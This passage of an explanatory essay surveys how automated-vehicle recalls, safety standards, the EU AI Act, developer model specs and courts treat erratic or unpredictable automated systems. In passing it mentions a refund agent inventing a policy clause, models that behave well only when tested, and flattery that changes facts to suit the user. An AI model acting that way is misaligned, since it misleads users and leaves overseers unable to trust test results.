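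The second column doesn't show which vehicles were the most erratic. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) counts every time a Cruise car braked harder than a set threshold, even when braking hard was the right response. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) counts only collisions. None of the figures is adjusted for how far the vehicles drove.

Counting collisions can also miss harm. The Zoox inquiry would not have counted injuries to test drivers from braking alone, which did happen at the company. NHTSA closed the case after Zoox presented data showing that a software update had solved the problem, but Zoox drivers were still complaining of hard braking in July 2026.

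Intermittent faults are hard to prove. In the CR-V and Accord investigation, NHTSA noted that many owners said their dealer could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. A fault that appears on one drive in 200 will almost certainly not appear on a single test drive, so inconsistency can protect a manufacturer from complaints that a test drive would quickly confirm if the fault were consistent.

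### Closed lanes and unexpected movements

Waymo's recalls show that American regulators don't always wait for an injury. In July 2026 the company recalled its cars because they might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists as possible causes that the software failed to recognise the zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards.

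Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the problem continued, with eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that the last three came days after a software update meant to keep the cars away from such lanes. The California DMV then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and, on 19 November, recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars.

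Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company was still working on a permanent fix in late November.

The rates of the two problems are hard to compare, because the reports of phantom braking built up over several years in 695,000 cars, while Waymo's much smaller fleet entered closed lanes 11 times in about six weeks. Neither problem injured anyone, and the regulators seem to have considered how serious the next incident could be. A brief loss of speed rarely kills anyone, but a car travelling at freeway speed among construction workers easily could.

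The Waymo cars may not have been erratic. If the software always misread a certain arrangement of cones, its mistake was consistent. The DMV didn't need to settle this before acting. But it stressed that the incursions kept happening, which fits the warning-sign view, because each one was further evidence that the cars might hit someone.

The recall Waymo filed on the same day is a better example of input sensitivity. Waymo filed it after a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. An officer's instruction still applies when the officer is briefly out of sight, just as Elaine Herzberg's path across the road in Tempe stayed the same each time Uber's software reclassified her. Waymo had corrected the fault by 6 November.

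A recall's name sometimes refers directly to unpredictability. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026) covers 223 vehicles from the robotaxi company Avride because their software could make them change lanes or veer without leaving a safe distance. But the only consequence it lists is a higher crash risk. The vehicles had also already been in crashes, 16 by May according to KEDT's *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (2026), with one minor injury.

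### Flight software, reactors and factory robots

Some engineering rules restrict variation itself. Rabanser and colleagues give two American examples: flight-critical software must run deterministically, and digital computers in nuclear reactors must respond within set time limits.

A computer can calculate everything correctly and still fail a rule about response times. Suppose a reactor's computer has one second to trigger a shutdown. A computer that usually takes 0.2 seconds but occasionally takes three would fail, while one that always takes 0.9 seconds would pass, although it is much slower on average. The reactor's designers need to know the longest the computer might take to respond.

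These rules still exist to prevent harm. Rabanser and colleagues also cite American aviation's target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Flight experience alone can't confirm that target in advance, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years, or 114 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. Regulators therefore need properties they can check before aircraft enter service. Determinism is useful because software that passes a test once will pass the same test again.

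ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, takes a similar approach to machines that work near people. Its 2025 revision sets explicit requirements for functional safety, meaning how reliably protective controls such as stops and speed limits must work. It also now includes guidance on contact between robots and people that used to be in a separate document. An unreliable emergency stop is a fault under such a standard even if nobody was near the robot when it failed. An arm that twitches harmlessly within its speed and force limits is much less likely to count as a fault, because the standard addresses hazards rather than how smoothly a robot moves.

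Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose a stricter standard for AI, under which a correct answer would still count as a failure if the system reached it by invalid reasoning. Repeated runs would also have to avoid contradicting one another when the system reports that it is certain. If a system detects that it can't support an answer and passes the question to a person, that would count as a success.

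Under this non-binding proposal, the airline's refund agent would fail if it invented the policy clause it relied on, even if the claim it paid was valid. But if it reported only 60 per cent confidence, it could change its answer between runs without breaking the rule about contradictions. Pan and colleagues want evidence that a system will perform correctly across repeated use, so their reasons fit the warning-sign view.

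### The EU's consistency requirement

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which binds companies, requires "high-risk" AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". High-risk AI includes systems used in hiring, credit decisions and public benefits, as well as safety components in some products.

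The words "in those respects" narrow this requirement. Suppose a hiring program assesses suitable applicants correctly on 80 per cent of runs in both January and June. Its accuracy is consistent, even if the same applicant would pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday. A regulator might decide that 80 per cent is not accurate enough, but it would be objecting to the program's errors rather than its inconsistency.

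Another part of the article is more relevant to erratic behaviour because it requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the systems and in their surroundings. A program that rejected an applicant because the layout of their CV had changed could plausibly break this requirement.

A company can break Article 15 before anyone is harmed, and the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for failing to meet such duties. The Act's stated aims include protecting fundamental rights as well as health and safety. For example, a job applicant whom a program rejects arbitrarily may have a complaint about equal treatment even if another employer hires her the next day.

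The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### What developers ask of their models

AI companies also write rules for their own models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, weighs fixed rules against case-by-case judgement. Fixed rules make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate, and they make violations easier to spot, but they can't anticipate every situation. Anthropic therefore generally prefers judgement and keeps absolute prohibitions for a few extreme cases, such as helping someone build weapons capable of mass casualties.

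The constitution accepts that an absolute prohibition will occasionally give the wrong result but holds that reliable refusal is worth it. This is an argument about expected harm. An occasional needless refusal does little harm, while a single wrong exception could kill thousands of people, so predictability matters most where one failure would be a disaster.

Anthropic also wants Claude to have a stable character. Claude may change its tone to suit a conversation, but its values should stay the same, and it should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Part of the reason is safety. Tests reveal little about a model that behaves well only when tested, and a model whose values shift under pressure is easier to misuse. Anthropic also hopes that stability would be good for Claude itself, if Claude has any wellbeing. That reason doesn't depend on harm to people, but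 it still concerns an effect on someone, if Claude counts as someone.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, also contains some rules that no user or business customer can override. If two of these rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. The Model Spec addresses input sensitivity more directly where it states that the factual content of an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases it. The main worry is flattery, as when a model changes its account of the facts because the user sounds sure of something else.

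A model that did this would break the rule even if the user never acted on the answer. But when two factual answers conflict, at least one is wrong, so the rule may be meant to prevent errors and keep users' trust. The rule doesn't show that OpenAI considers sensitivity to wording bad in itself.

### Should courts presume that AI is unpredictable?

In negligence cases, courts often ask whether someone could reasonably have foreseen the harm they caused. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that this test works badly for AI. Users can't easily foresee what an AI system will do, because they tend to assume it thinks like a person. Developers could learn much more by testing it, but they have little incentive to look for dangerous behaviour or publish what they find.

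Rane proposes a legal presumption that AI behaviour differs fundamentally from human behaviour and is less predictable. A court would assume this unless the companies that make or use the system provided evidence to overturn it in a particular case. They could publish detailed analyses of how the system behaves, let independent testers try it on a representative range of real uses, and release data and code so others could check the results. They would also need a review process before anyone used the system for a new purpose.

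Rane's presumption would matter most in arguments over who should have prevented an accident. Rane discusses a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla argued that the driver should have paid attention and stepped in, but the jury was not persuaded. The presumption would make it harder for a company to blame a driver for not anticipating its software's mistake, unless the company had investigated and disclosed how the software was likely to fail. Rane compares this with strict liability for defective products, which also puts the burden on the party that knows more.

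OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish safety-test results for major models, so Rane goes too far in writing that the main developers don't publicly reveal their testing of how their systems could go wrong. But those companies choose most of the tests themselves, so the argument for independent testing still holds.

AI is also unlikely to be less predictable than people at everything. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, the best model answered easy questions very consistently, although a user could not have guessed which few it would keep getting wrong. Rane's presumption is therefore more convincing as a claim about predictability than about consistency.

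The presumption would help decide who pays once someone has been harmed, but it wouldn't make unpredictable behaviour unlawful. It would also encourage companies to test beforehand so that they could rebut it. A second presumption in Rane's proposal would apply earlier, and says that nobody should use AI for decisions that carry a significant possibility of harm to people unless its makers or users can justify doing so. This too depends on expected harm, so it wouldn't restrict an erratic brainstorming tool.

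### Arbitrary decisions in court

The law comes closest to treating erratic behaviour as wrong in itself when it deals with public bodies. American courts can set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and a decision can be arbitrary if the agency treats similar cases differently without a good explanation. If an agency decided benefit claims the way the refund agent decides refunds, a refused claimant could challenge the decision for lacking consistent reasons. Fuller and Raz defended the idea that people should be able to rely on published rules, and this standard gives that idea some legal force. The standard doesn't apply to an airline, which is a private company.

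Even then, someone who sues in an American federal court must usually show that the defendant caused them a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court applied this requirement to risks that never materialised. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had wrongly marked thousands of people's files as possible matches for names on a government list that includes suspected terrorists. The Court allowed the 1,853 people whose files were sent to other businesses to seek damages. For another 6,332 people, there was no evidence that the company had sent the misleading file to anyone. The Court held that they could not seek damages for the risk that it would be sent.

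The airline customer who got her refund, and never knew she might not get it, would probably fail for the same reason. The Court noted, however, that these people had not shown that the risk itself had caused them another injury, such as emotional distress, and it left open whether distress would have been enough. A customer who knew about the agent's record and spent weeks worrying about her refund would therefore have a better argument than one who knew nothing.
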